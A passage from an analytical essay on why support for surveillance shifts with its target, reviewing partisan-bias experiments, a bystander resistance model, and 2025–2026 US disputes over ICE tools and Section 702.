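The YouGov poll and Caton and Mullinix's experiments did not hold the danger constant in this way, so honest disagreement about who is dangerous could explain their results.

Even the stricter experiments hold only past conduct constant, so respondents can still expect one group to do worse in future. This matters more for monitoring, which depends on predicting what people will do, than for a prison sentence, which is mostly a response to what someone has already done. A partisan gap in support for surveillance is therefore easier to defend than the same gap in sentencing. Researchers could test this defence by giving all respondents the same credible estimate of each group's risk of violence. If the partisan gap remained, different beliefs about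 danger couldn't fully explain it.

General fear of crime doesn't seem to explain much. Conrey and Haney (2024), in *Understanding Attitudes Toward Police Surveillance*, asked 131 students and 299 people recruited online how acceptable they found ten police tools, including facial recognition, plate readers and software that predicts crime. Fear of crime did not predict acceptance in either group after accounting for age, gender, race, education and politics.

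Legal authoritarianism predicted acceptance much better than fear of crime did. People who score high on it trust the police and courts and worry less about the rights of the accused. In the online sample, a one standard deviation increase in legal authoritarianism was associated with a 0.52 standard deviation increase in acceptance, compared with 0.08 for fear of crime. Conrey and Haney note that fear of terrorism, by contrast, has predicted support for government surveillance in several earlier studies. They suggest that the authorities present counterterrorism surveillance as a way to prevent attacks, whereas people may think of street cameras as a way to solve crimes afterwards.

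These results don't refute the danger explanation. Fear of crime is worry about becoming a victim, and someone who worries little about that can still think a particular militia is dangerous. Conrey and Haney's survey also didn't specify whom the police would be watching, so it shows who accepts surveillance in general, not why the target matters.

### When people could be targets themselves

If people mainly want to protect themselves, they should object most to systems that could catch them. The evidence on scope fits this well. Germans preferred surveillance of suspects to surveillance of everyone, and in Karpa and Rochlitz's experiment, young Americans were less willing than older ones to accept a system that could find protesters.

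The same reasoning can make people relaxed about surveillance. Conrey and Haney recall that when Americans learned about the NSA's database of phone records in 2006, some were scandalised while others felt they had nothing to hide. They also found that people who accepted monitoring by companies, employers and neighbours were more accepting of police surveillance. This may be because most people encounter surveillance every day and rarely notice any harm from it.

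In both samples of one study, people were less accepting of software that predicts which individuals will commit crimes than of software that predicts where crimes will happen. On a five-point scale, the online group gave the first an average rating of 2.83 and the second 3.59. This may be because people can imagine being wrongly marked as future criminals, but respondents may also have thought that predictions about individuals are less accurate or less fair.

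Self-interest may also affect how much party matters. Druckman, Klar and colleagues argue in *Partisan Hostility and American Democracy* that partisanship is most powerful when politicians send clear signals and an issue is unlikely to have direct personal consequences. Monitoring the other side's activists meets both conditions once party leaders have spoken about it. A plate reader doesn't meet the second condition because it records every driver, which fits the smaller gap between the parties on that tool.

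However, risk to oneself can't fully explain why the target matters. Few respondents in the sentencing experiments can have expected to be convicted of arson, yet on average they wanted longer sentences for offenders from the other party.

### Dislike of the other party

In Phillips and colleagues' experiment, only people who clearly preferred one party favoured offenders from that party. That fits the dislike explanation, but something else, such as closer attention to partisan news, could cause both the dislike and the favouritism. A stronger test is to change how much people dislike the other party and see whether that changes what they would allow the government to do to it.

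Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability*, did this in five survey experiments. The title's "affective polarization" means hostility between supporters of different parties. Four of the experiments used a trust game with two players:

1. The first player receives some money and decides how much of it to send to the second.
2. The researchers triple whatever the first player sends.
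3. The second player decides how much to send back.

Every participant was the second player and believed that the first belonged to the other party. In three rounds, the supposed opponent sent either a large share of the money or nothing, apparently because of the participant's party. Generosity greatly improved participants' feelings towards the other party and made them less uncomfortable about the idea of mixing with its members.

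The game did not change participants' support for democratic norms. The questions covered partisan violence and specific cases in which breaking a norm would help the participant's own party. The fifth experiment replaced the game with corrections of false beliefs about the other party and a request to think about a friend who supported it. Support for norms again did not change.

Voelkel, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not necessarily improve anti-democratic attitudes*, reached the same conclusion in three studies with 2,341, 2,021 and 4,023 participants. Some participants described a friend from the other party, and some learned what its supporters really thought about policy. Others watched a video about Joe Biden's friendship with the Republican senator John McCain, while a comparison group watched one about the history of neckties. Feelings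 towards the other party improved by about 2 to 4 points on a 101-point scale, but support for undemocratic candidates, suppressing the other party's votes and political violence did not change.

These findings are serious evidence against the idea that dislike alone makes people abandon their principles, because people who came to dislike their opponents less did not become more willing to protect those opponents' rights.

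One objection is that a change of 2 to 4 points is small, although the trust game had a larger effect and still left norms unchanged. Broockman and colleagues also mostly reduced hostility and measured the results immediately, so they can't rule out that rising hostility erodes norms, or that the effect builds up over years. They changed only feelings about the other party, so favouritism could still come from people's loyalty to their own.

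Other experiments have had different results. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro and Chu), a much larger project, compared the effects of 25 short interventions on partisan hostility and support for undemocratic practices. The Niskanen Center's *How to Reduce Partisan Animosity* reports that many of them reduced hostility and some reduced support for undemocratic practices. Only some did both, which suggests that the two attitudes are partly separate.

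The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous* describes an experiment that researchers from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands ran in nine democracies. They told some participants that people on opposite sides have a lot in common and asked them to name at least three similarities. Overall, this made participants less willing to discriminate against opponents and more supportive of democratic principles, but it had no such effect in the United States. Lars Erik Berntzen, one of the researchers, suggests that American hostility may be too high for an experiment to reduce. But the trust game did reduce hostility among Americans, which is evidence against his explanation.

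The most important reply, for surveillance, is that none of these experiments asked about it. Most people can recognise that ignoring an election result is an attack on democracy, but monitoring an opposing group can look like ordinary law enforcement. People may therefore notice less conflict with their principles and let their feelings influence them more.

The closest evidence is correlational. *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America*, a review, describes a study in which more hostile partisans were more likely to want the other party investigated for corruption. They were no more likely to endorse tear gas, which the similar work mentioned earlier also covered. In another study in the review, more hostile partisans were no more likely to want to punish speech by people from the other party, because their reactions depended on what the speaker had said.

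Dislike is therefore a plausible cause of the target effect, but nobody has demonstrated this for surveillance. Some favouritism may instead come from people following their party's leaders. According to a Polarization Research Lab summary, some researchers argue that strong partisans oppose constitutional protections when their party is in power and support them when it isn't. If so, warmer feelings towards opponents would change little while leaders kept giving the same signals.

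### Seeing different facts

People's politics can affect what they think a group did. The danger explanation leaves this out, because it assumes that people first learn what a group did and then decide how to treat it.

Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, in *They Saw a Protest* (2012), asked people to act as jurors in a lawsuit brought by protesters after the police had broken up their demonstration. The police said the protesters had threatened people and blocked a building, while the protesters said they had only argued passionately. Everyone watched the same video, but half the participants believed it showed a protest against abortion outside a clinic, and the rest believed it showed a protest outside a military recruitment centre against "don't ask, don't tell", the policy that excluded openly gay people from the armed forces.

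The Cultural Cognition Project's *I see “They Saw a Protest”* explains that the footage came from counter-demonstrations against the Westboro Baptist Church, a group known for its anti-gay protests. In a pretest, judges and lawyers believed either story about the footage.

The researchers grouped participants by cultural outlook. Hierarchical people are more comfortable with ranks and traditional authority than egalitarian people are, and communitarians put the group's needs ahead of individual choice more often than individualists do. The table shows how many participants in each group saw protesters blocking pedestrians, according to a passage from the paper quoted on the forum Hacker News.

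| Outlook | Abortion clinic | Recruitment centre | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical communitarians | 39% | 74% | +35 points |
| Hierarchical individualists | 62% | 83% | +21 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 56% | 35% | −21 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 76% | 45% | −31 |

Each group was more likely to see blocking when the protesters' cause conflicted with its values. A shared stereotype, such as a belief that abortion protesters often block doors, can't explain this, because it would have moved every group in the same direction. But the groups may have had different stereotypes and used them to interpret ambiguous moments. The groups' outlooks also match political parties only roughly.

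This weakens the danger defence. Someone may sincerely support monitoring a group because its members obstruct people, but may have seen obstruction only because of the group's cause. American law lets the authorities act against threats and obstruction but not against an unpopular message. That distinction also protects people less if jurors see threats wherever they dislike the message.

Hennessey, Feinberg and Wilson (2021), in *How political partisanship can shape memories and perceptions of identical protest events*, found false memories that followed the same pattern. They showed 351 Americans 87 seconds of footage from the peaceful Women's March of January 2017 and asked how often they had seen various things, including nine unflattering ones that weren't in the video. On average, Trump supporters reported seeing 1.6 of the nine and everyone else 0.9. For example, 14% of Trump supporters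 and 5% of the others remembered people breaking windows.

The two groups didn't differ in their memory of things that were in the video, or of neutral things that weren't, such as pets, so Trump supporters weren't simply less attentive. But most people in both groups remembered no broken windows. The study also had no video of a pro-Trump event, so it can't show whether Trump's opponents would make similar mistakes about his supporters.

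The authorities' behaviour can also make a group look dangerous. In *How Police Behavior Shapes Perceptions of Protests*, English, White and Eckhouse gave 2,710 Americans a news story about a Black Lives Matter march. Half also saw a sentence about armed police and a photograph of them behind barricades. On five-point scales, these readers scored 0.15 points higher on calling the event violent and 0.21 points higher on saying that the protesters had violent intentions. Their support for the protesters didn't fall significantly.

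The effects were small, but they came from one sentence and a photograph. They appeared among white respondents and were close to zero among Black respondents, although the experiment wasn't designed to compare racial groups.

A heavy police presence is also an unreliable sign of danger. English, White and Eckhouse collected data on more than 1,000 Black Lives Matter protests between 2014 and 2017. The characteristics they recorded, including size, timing and tactics, explained no more than 30% of the variation in whether police attended, made arrests or used crowd control. People who infer danger from the number of officers are therefore partly responding to local police decisions. If visible surveillance works in the same way, watching a group could make it seem more dangerous and so increase support for watching it. Nobody in this experiment saw cameras or drones, so that remains a guess.

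### Labels that each side fills in

Respondents have to decide for themselves who words such as "terrorist", "extremist" and "unauthorised protest" refer to. When Caton and Mullinix left the terrorists unlabelled, respondents from each party probably pictured different people, and Karpa suggests that the same happened with unauthorised protests.

Even a party's name can work as a vague label. The review of research on hostility and democracy describes an experiment in which partisans rated members of the other party who were described as moderate, as extreme, or simply as "Democrats" or "Republicans". They rated people with only the party label as negatively as the extremists, although most partisans in the data were moderate. In another study the review cites, respondents thought that 31.7% of Democrats were lesbian, gay or bisexual, when the true figure in the sample was 6.3%. A question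 about monitoring "Republican activists" may therefore measure attitudes towards the most extreme Republicans respondents can imagine.

Broockman and colleagues argue that partisan hostility affects answers to abstract questions because respondents have no other information to base them on, whereas a real decision comes with facts about the case. A poll about monitoring "activists" may therefore show a larger partisan gap than one about a named group with a known record.

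But vague wording can also hide a gap when each party pictures a different group, as in the invented example about "extremists".

A vague label lets fear, self-interest or dislike affect survey answers without anyone having to state which group they mean. The same is true outside surveys, because the officials who run a surveillance programme can decide whom a broad category covers.

| Explanation | Prediction | Best evidence |
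|---|---|---|
| Perceived danger | The target effect disappears when people think both groups are equally dangerous | Norwegians accepted more wiretapping of extremists with opposite ideologies |
| Risk to oneself | Support falls when the respondent could be among those watched | Germans preferred surveillance of suspects to surveillance of everyone |
| Dislike of the other party | People become fairer to opponents when hostility falls | Mixed: people without a party preference sentenced both sides alike, but Broockman and colleagues and Voelkel and colleagues reduced hostility without changing support for democratic norms |
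| Perception | People with different values report different facts after seeing the same event | Kahan and colleagues changed only the supposed cause of a protest, and this changed who saw blocking |
| Vague labels | Answers change when researchers name the group | The effect of naming white nationalists differed between Republicans and Democrats |

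## What shifting support means for lasting consent

A surveillance system can outlast the government that builds it, so a majority in one poll is weak evidence that people will still accept the system after the next election. Durable consent is public support that holds whichever party governs and whichever group the authorities watch. Worst-case support, which isn't a standard term in survey research, is the lowest approval a surveillance system gets across the groups it might target and the people who might control it.

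Suppose a country has two parties with equal numbers of voters. In each party, 60% approve of a surveillance tool when the government uses it on the other party, and 20% approve when the government uses it on their own. Overall approval is 40% whichever party is the target, so a pollster would report that the tool is unpopular and that opinion about it never changes. Yet whenever a government uses the tool on the opposition, 60% of its own voters, whose support it needs to keep, approve.

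Worst-case support is also 40% for the whole public here, but it is 20% within each party, so it has to be calculated by party. The table adds two more invented tools.

| Tool (invented) | Approval within a party when used on the other party | Approval within a party when used on itself | Overall approval | Worst case within a party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| B | 90% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
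| C | 58% | 54% | 56% | 54% |

Tool B has the most support in a national poll, but its support within a party falls by 60 points when that party becomes the target. Although Tool C polls slightly lower, most people in both parties accept it even when it is used on their own side, so only C comes close to having lasting consent.

Nobody has measured worst-case support for a real AI tool, which would take an experiment that varies both the target and the administration. Older polls offer some hints. Overall approval of NSA surveillance barely changed between the Bush and Obama administrations even though the parties swapped sides, so the steady average did not reflect durable consent. Support for monitoring suspected terrorists looks more durable, since 80% of Democrats accepted it in a 2025 YouGov poll, under a Republican president. But Democrats and Republicans could have had different people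 in mind when they answered.

The measure has weaknesses too. The lowest of several survey results tends to be too low by chance. If true approval were 50% in four groups of 250 respondents, the lowest of the four results would average about 47%. The measure also depends on which targets count as possible. Few people want the government to monitor children, but that has no bearing on whether they would protect their opponents. A fair comparison uses targets that have done the same thing and leaves out those the law already protects.

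High worst-case support doesn't prove that a measure is just. In the German conjoint experiment by Karpa and Rochlitz, people who saw society as a zero-sum contest were more willing to have everyone watched. Their consent might well survive a change of government, but Karpa and Rochlitz call it a form of authoritarianism.

### When one group stands by

Shifting support would matter less if most people objected whenever the government abused anyone. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) uses game theory to explain why they often don't. Rulers respect limits when citizens would resist a violation together, because it is then in their own interest. But citizens have different stakes, which makes it hard for them to act together. A ruler can exploit this by abusing one group and sharing the proceeds with another.

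A small game with invented payoffs shows the problem:

- Two groups each hold 8.
- The ruler's attack takes 3 from its target and gives 1 to the other group, the bystander.
- Resisting costs a group 1, and the attack fails only if both groups resist.

If nobody resists, the target ends up with 5 and the bystander with 9. If both resist, the attack fails and each has 8 − 1 = 7. The target would resist if the bystander helped, because 7 is better than 5, but helping would leave the bystander 2 worse off. So in a single round the bystander does nothing. The target knows this and submits, because resisting alone would leave it with 4.

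The bystander's choice can change when the game repeats. If joint resistance ends the attacks for good, each group gets 8 in every later round. If the bystander does nothing, the attacks continue, and it is the target in each later round with probability p. Its average payoff in those rounds is then 5p + 9(1 − p) = 9 − 4p. Ending the attacks therefore gives the bystander 8 − (9 − 4p) = 4p − 1 more per round.

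Later payoffs count for less than present ones. If a payoff one round away has weight d, one two rounds away has weight d², and so on, and the weights add up to d/(1 − d). Helping is worthwhile when the later gains cover the 2 lost now:

(4p − 1) × d/(1 − d) ≥ 2

At d = 0.9, d/(1 − d) equals 9, so 4p − 1 must be at least 2/9 and p at least about 0.31. A bystander that sees its chance of becoming the target as lower than that does better by letting the attack happen.

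In partisan politics, p is roughly a party's chance of being out of power. A party that expects to win four elections in five has a p of 0.2, which makes 4p − 1 negative. It gains from the attacks on average, so it won't help however patient it is. Two evenly matched parties each have a p of 0.5, and both should help at d = 0.9. Mutual defense is at risk when one or both parties expect to stay in power. If each expects to win three elections in four, neither will defend the other, even though their forecasts can't both be right.

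The required p also rises when people are less patient. If a round is a four-year presidential term and people discount the future by 10% a year, d is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and the required p is about 0.51. Two evenly matched parties would then just fail to protect each other. Hostility also raises the required p. If partisans get 2 instead of 1 from an attack on their opponents, because they feel safer or enjoy it, the required p is about 0.47 at d = 0.9.

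Weingast's own solution is more hopeful because it relies on a harsher threat. As *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) describes it, a ruler who sees either group stand by attacks both groups from then on, and the groups stop helping each other. With the payoffs above, a group that stands by gets 9 in that round and 5 in every later round, while a group that resists gets 7 and then 8. Helping is the better choice when 3 × d/(1 − d) ≥ 2, which requires a d of only 0.4 or more. The probability p doesn't matter here, because even the favoured group will be attacked if it stands by. This threat fits a dictator who no longer needs allies better than an elected president who depends on one party's voters.

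The same game also has a stable outcome in which the ruler attacks one group forever and nobody resists. The theory shows that mutual protection can sustain itself, but does not explain how people would get there. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, describe constitutions in this approach as self-enforcing pacts among citizens who differ. Such a pact requires both sides to recognise the same act as a violation, which is difficult if each regards surveillance of the other as ordinary policing.

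Cason and Mui tested the game on students at two universities, using neutral wording. Each group of three had one leader and two responders. Playing repeatedly with the same people reduced divide-and-conquer attacks, but leaders still chose them at least half the time. Leaders also retaliated. Among the eight-round games in which attacks persisted, the bystander resisted the first attack without the target's help in nine, and in eight of those the leader attacked that bystander next.

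Resistance could still work. Leaders tried to divide the responders and later gave up in 30 of the eight-round games, and the bystander had resisted in 26 of those. Bystanders resisted more often when the experimenters shuffled the responders' labels every round so that the leader couldn't tell who had objected. Attacks also fell substantially when the responders could send each other private messages about what they intended to do.

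Both of those changes depended on the leaders in Cason and Mui's experiment lacking certain information. A government that can identify protesters or read their messages to each other has that information. Surveillance could therefore weaken the resistance that would otherwise limit it, although the experiment didn't test this.

### Whether scattered dislikes protect everyone

Sullivan and colleagues found that people's dislikes are scattered across different groups, a pattern known as pluralistic intolerance. This can protect groups even if no one defends an opponent. If five groups are each the least liked of 20% of the public, and people want to repress only the group they like least, a ban on any one of them has 20% support.

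The first condition for this protection is that no single group attracts most of the dislike. When Gibson asked Americans in 2005 to name up to three groups they disliked, about 75% named the Ku Klux Klan and over 60% named Nazis, according to Stevens (2019), in *Intolerance and Repression in the United States a Half-Century After McCarthyism*. In Mutz's panel from 2020 to 2022, people mostly wanted to restrict right-leaning groups, which also fits poorly with the idea that dislikes are evenly scattered.

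People who don't dislike a group must also refuse to join in repressing it. According to Mutz, Sniderman and colleagues objected that people who tolerate the extreme left are unlikely to defend the extreme right. Gibson's 2005 survey suggests that many would join in the repression instead. Majorities supported banning rallies by radical Muslims and by US Communists, 46.9% supported banning those of atheists, and 39.1% those of religious fundamentalists. These figures add up to more than 180%, so the average respondent would have banned rallies by nearly two of the four groups. This agrees with the finding in *Pluralistic Intolerance in America* that people who would repress one side would also repress the other.

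The last condition is that repression must require a majority of the whole public. In the example of the tool with 40% approval, dislike is evenly balanced and neither party ever faces a majority against it, yet each government has its own voters' permission to use the tool. General-purpose surveillance makes this condition harder to meet. A legislature that wants to outlaw a party has to pass a law that names or describes it, which opponents can vote against. But officials who have a face-searching system can start looking for a new group without asking the public again.

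Gibson has also questioned whether scattered intolerance is harmless when it doesn't lead to bans. *Intolerance and political repression in the United States* (Gibson, 2008) compared surveys from 1954 to 2005 and found that Americans felt less free than in the McCarthy era, even though intolerance may have declined. Good Authority's *Is Joe McCarthy still with us?* reports that 68% would have stopped a Communist from giving a speech in 1954, compared with 54% in 2005. But by 2005 about 40% thought the government wouldn't let them organise public meetings to oppose it, and only 52% felt free to do all three of giving a critical speech, holding such a meeting and organising a protest march.

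Gibson argues that the hostility of the 1950s fell on Communists, so most other people felt free, whereas by 2005 many different groups had sympathisers who felt unwelcome. The surveys can't establish that cause. The September 11 attacks four years earlier and the war in Iraq could have made people warier of the government for other reasons. If Gibson is right, though, when dislike spreads across many groups, severe repression of a few people gives way to a milder loss of freedom for many, and a surveillance system that can be aimed at anyone might make that loss worse.

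### Whether surveillance only grows

Shifting support would do less damage if each new government dismantled the surveillance it had opposed. Karpa and Rochlitz suggest that this may not happen in countries that swing between more and less authoritarian government, among which they include Turkey, Hungary and the United States. Surveillance infrastructure there could act as a ratchet, letting a country move towards harsher rule and then stopping it from moving back. They raise this possibility while reviewing earlier research and didn't test it in their experiments on the digital archive.

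The hypothetical tool with 60% and 20% support shows how opinion alone could keep a surveillance tool in place through changes of government. Opposition voters want to remove the tool, but their party lacks the power to do it. Once their party wins, it has that power, but by then most of its voters approve of the tool because the targets have changed.

Karpa points to money and data as practical reasons why surveillance systems survive. In 2025 Congress gave Immigration and Customs Enforcement $75 billion, available until September 2029, eight months into the next presidential term. Karpa also argues that once agencies and contractors have shared data, nobody can undo the sharing. Costs of War (2023), a research project at Brown University, concluded that mass surveillance infrastructure had proved very difficult to roll back, and that secrecy and complexity made it hard even to separate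 from the rest of the security services.

Congress can, however, withdraw a surveillance power, and an agency can delete the data it collected, at least when it holds the only copy that matters. A federal appeals court ruled the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records unlawful in May 2015, and Congress voted to end it the following month. In 2018 the NSA began deleting the call records gathered under the narrower programme that replaced it, because phone companies had sent some records it wasn't allowed to have. The agency later gave up that programme.

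The case of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search many kinds of personal records for signs of terrorism, is harder to classify. Congress cut off its funding in 2003, but other agencies continued parts of the work under other names. In China, as Karpa and Rochlitz note, mass protests in November 2022 forced the government to back down on its pandemic policy. The government eased restrictions on movement, which is different from removing the cameras.

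Karpa and Rochlitz also think people may boycott or subvert a digital system once they see it as repressive, which would make it less useful to the government. This could restrain a platform that needs people to sign up, but not plate readers or facial recognition, which don't need the cooperation of the people they record.

In Karpa and Rochlitz's Russian survey, people who relied on state-controlled media were more supportive of the archive in every version of the question, including the one about protesters. They may already have trusted the government more. But if state media do raise support, a government that controls them could keep public consent even after it started to abuse the system, which would make the system even harder to reverse.

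The ratchet remains a plausible conjecture, but the cases on both sides are famous ones, which makes them a biased sample. A better test would be to list every surveillance programme that existed when the party in power changed and record what happened to its legal authority, funding, equipment and data over the next four years. Funding and legal authority would probably be the easiest to reverse.

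### Whether public opinion decides

A more basic objection is that focusing on the public may be a mistake, because elites and courts decide who gets watched. In *Political Intolerance and Political Repression During the McCarthy Red Scare*, Gibson (1988) compared the repressive laws that US states passed in that period with the opinions of elites and of the public. He found that elites, rather than the masses, generally seemed responsible. This is evidence against the elitist theory of democracy, which holds that an intolerant public pushes for repression and more tolerant leaders resist it.

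If surveillance works the same way, a poll showing a double standard is poor evidence of what a government will do. But comparing states could understate the public's role. Stevens reports that only 2.3% of the 4,933 members of the public in Stouffer's survey would have left an admitted Communist's rights completely unrestricted. Hostility that widespread may have varied too little between states to explain why some passed harsher laws than others, but it could still have made all of those laws possible.

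Leaders also act on what they believe the public wants. Berinsky and Lenz (2014) argue in *Red Scare?* that politicians stood by during Joseph McCarthy's campaign partly because they took the results of Senate races as evidence that the public supported him. Party leaders today have far more polling, but a politician who reads only the national average could similarly misjudge support for surveillance, and one who reads only the figures for the party's own voters would see enough support to continue it.

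Courts depend on others to carry out their rulings, and a president who wants to ignore a ruling also needs officials to follow orders. *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn, 2013) focuses on the administrators who receive unlawful orders rather than on citizens. An official who refuses alone takes a risk, but if a law is well publicised, officials can all know which orders are illegitimate and expect each other to refuse. The bystander problem may be easier to solve among a few thousand officials than among millions of voters.

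Expectations about the next election matter for officials too. Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech (2018), in *Consolidated democracy, constitutional stability, and the rule of law*, argue that civil servants and police have a reason to disobey unlawful orders if they expect the next government to follow the law and not enforce what the current one did illegally. An official who thinks the ruling party will stay in power has less reason to refuse, just as a bystander party with a low p has less reason to help. AI may weaken this restraint by reducing the number of people who have to cooperate. Identifying everyone at a rally used to take many officers, any of whom could refuse or talk to a reporter. With facial recognition, one analyst might be enough.

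## Surveillance by the state: immigration enforcement, warrantless searches and the Pentagon dispute

Survey respondents usually judge hypothetical programmes, but in 2025 and 2026 Americans could react to three real disputes over surveillance. Immigration agents used face-scanning, tracking and data-linking tools on protesters and other citizens as well as immigrants. Congress let the main law on warrantless collection of foreigners' communications lapse after nearly all House Democrats voted against extending it. The Pentagon cut off the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. In each dispute, who was targeted, who ran the surveillance and what was in the news changed together, so these disputes can't show the effect of the target alone, as an experiment can.

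### How immigration surveillance reached protesters

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) finds people partly by combining records that agencies used to keep separate. Gibbons-Shapiro (2026), in *Understanding ICE Surveillance and its Civil Rights Implications*, reports that ICE's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, has paid the data company Palantir more than $113 million to build profiles of individuals. The profiles draw on sources such as tax records and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Agents read them in apps such as Elite, which shows a person's address and criminal record, with a score estimating how recent and accurate the information is.

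License plate readers also record where people drive. Local police have searched the camera company Flock's database for immigration cases, even in states that forbid their police to enforce immigration law. The Illinois secretary of state found that Flock had illegally given Customs and Border Protection access to the state's cameras, and ordered the company to stop.

Mobile Fortify is an app that agents use on their phones to photograph people and run facial recognition. Agents sometimes trust the result over a document such as a birth certificate, according to Gibbons-Shapiro, although the software is less accurate for people with darker skin. Agents scan people they haven't yet identified, so they are bound to scan some citizens.

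ICE also watches protesters, legal observers and people who record arrests or try to prevent them. Gibbons-Shapiro describes software that breaks into phones without the owner clicking on anything, and agents who follow people through fake social media accounts and use equipment to locate protesters' phones without a warrant.

Gibbons-Shapiro, who was a master's student at the University of Michigan, argues for cutting the surveillance budget. Much of the account rests on press investigations, including one by The New York Times into ICE's operations in Minneapolis. The department has confirmed little. In April 2026 it acknowledged using a "specific tool" but didn't give members of Congress the documents they had requested about its oversight. There is therefore good evidence that the tools exist and have been used on citizens, but poor evidence of how often agents use them against protesters.

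### What the immigration polls found

PRRI's *Immigration Enforcement, ICE, and Civil Liberties in the Second Trump Administration* (2026) reports a survey of 5,479 adults conducted on February 10–18, 2026. Only 24% favoured letting ICE officers regularly carry out surveillance and arrests at places such as schools, hospitals and churches. Support was 54% among Republicans, 20% among independents and 5% among Democrats.

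The other question was about letting the government "collect personal data and build a database of Americans who protest government actions". Overall, 81% opposed this, including 93% of Democrats, 86% of independents and 65% of Republicans. The margin of error for differences between the parties is about 4 points, so chance can't explain why most Republicans accepted the first measure and rejected the second.

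The change of target is only one possible reason. The first question mentioned arrests and named ICE, which 73% of Republicans viewed favourably, while the second named only "the U.S. government". Republicans might also have thought about a future Democratic president when they read about a permanent database.

Another poll shows that most Republicans would not protect every US citizen from arrest by immigration officers. Pew Research Center surveyed 8,512 adults on January 20–26 for *How Americans See Immigration Officers' Behaviors and Civilian Actions* (2026), and asked whether it was acceptable for officers to arrest US citizens who help others avoid immigration enforcement. Overall, 44% said yes and 54% said no, but 76% of Republicans said yes, and an overwhelming majority of Democrats said no.

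The parties agreed more about citizens who watch the officers. Recording an arrest on video was acceptable to 89% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans. Telling others where officers were making arrests was acceptable to 80% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans, perhaps because sharing locations could help someone escape. Age mattered here too, as 48% of Republicans under 50 accepted sharing officers' locations, compared with 25% of older Republicans.

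### Why opinion of ICE fell

ICE became less popular while its surveillance spread. In PRRI's surveys, the share of Americans who viewed its officers favourably fell from 39% in September 2025 to 33% in February 2026, and from 78% to 73% among Republicans. The decline continued or at least held. *Americans' Views of ICE Grow More Negative* (Cerda, 2026) reports that by early October about two-thirds of Republicans viewed the agency favourably, down from 72% a year earlier, and 84% of Democrats viewed it unfavourably, up from 78%. General distrust of law enforcement doesn't explain this, since favourable views of local police rose from 63% to 67% in PRRI's surveys, though the question wording changed slightly.

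The evidence is mixed on whether people turned against ICE because its set of targets had widened. If that was the reason, they should also have become more protective of citizens and more worried about the right to dissent. Support for stripping citizenship from Americans "determined to be a threat to the country" and deporting them did fall, from 41% in December 2025 to 35% in February 2026, with declines in both parties. But over roughly the same winter, as reports of surveillance of protesters spread, the share of Republicans who thought the right to criticise the government had become less protected fell from 54% to 41%.

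While Americans turned against the agency, they became slightly harsher towards the people it was looking for. Support for holding immigrants who are in the country illegally in internment camps until deportation rose from 37% to 41%, with increases of about 4 points in each party.

The agents' conduct is a better explanation, and Pew's January survey offers a rough test of it. On January 24, partway through the survey, border agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, the second protester killed by federal immigration agents in the city that month. Republicans who answered afterwards were somewhat more likely than those who answered earlier to accept people recording officers and sharing their locations, and somewhat less likely to accept officers wearing masks or using someone's looks or language as a reason to check their immigration status.

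The timing of Pretti's killing was unrelated to the survey, which makes the comparison more informative than one between two polls taken months apart. But late respondents can differ from early ones, and Pew describes the shifts only as modest. The killing also can't be fully separated from the widening of targets, because it showed the public that immigration enforcement could endanger protesters.

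None of these figures show whether support for surveillance itself has changed. PRRI gives no earlier result for either of its surveillance questions, so it is unclear whether support for ICE's cameras and databases fell along with support for ICE.

### How Section 702 sweeps in Americans' messages

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each person. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explain how Americans' messages end up in the collection:

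1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write rules for choosing targets and for storing and searching what the agencies collect. A special court approves the rules for up to a year, but it doesn't approve individual targets.
2. The agencies select foreigners by phone number or email address. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025.
3. American phone and internet companies hand over the targets' communications, including any with people in the United States. Officials call this incidental collection.
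4. The FBI and other agencies can then search the stored messages for a particular American without a warrant.

The dispute is mostly about the last step. *Ranking Member Himes One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702* (2026), from House Intelligence Committee Democrats, defends the law by describing the targets as people such as spies, terrorists and hackers. The fact sheet from Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, says the agencies capture an American's information only when a target is talking to or about that person.

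Critics point to past abuse. Between 2020 and early 2022, FBI staff made more than 278,000 searches that broke the legal standards, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*. Those searched for included Black Lives Matter protesters and participants in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, so supporters of either party could see their own side among the victims. The FBI has since cut its searches for Americans' data from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, though the number rose to 7,413 in 2025.

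### The failed renewal of 2026

The law was due to expire in April 2026. Trump had once opposed it but now wanted an 18-month extension, according to PBS's *Trump urges extending FISA program as some lawmakers push for privacy protections*. His director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had sponsored a bill to repeal it when she was in Congress, but said newer protections had helped change her mind.

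Several attempts to renew Section 702 without reforms failed, and Congress settled for a 45-day extension. EPIC, a privacy group that campaigns for reforms such as a warrant requirement, blames the deadlock on congressional leaders' refusal to allow votes on them (*702 Bipartisan Coalition Letter*, 2026).

Trump then put Bill Pulte, a housing official and loyalist, in temporary charge of the office that coordinates the spy agencies. A procedural vote failed in the Senate on June 5, when seven Republicans joined the Democrats (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). Six days later the House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218. Seven Democrats voted for it and 19 Republicans voted against it (DeCamp, *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers*, 2026).

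| House vote on renewal | Democrats in favour | President |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 147, or 71% of the caucus | Joe Biden |
| June 2026 | 7, or about 3% of those voting | Donald Trump |

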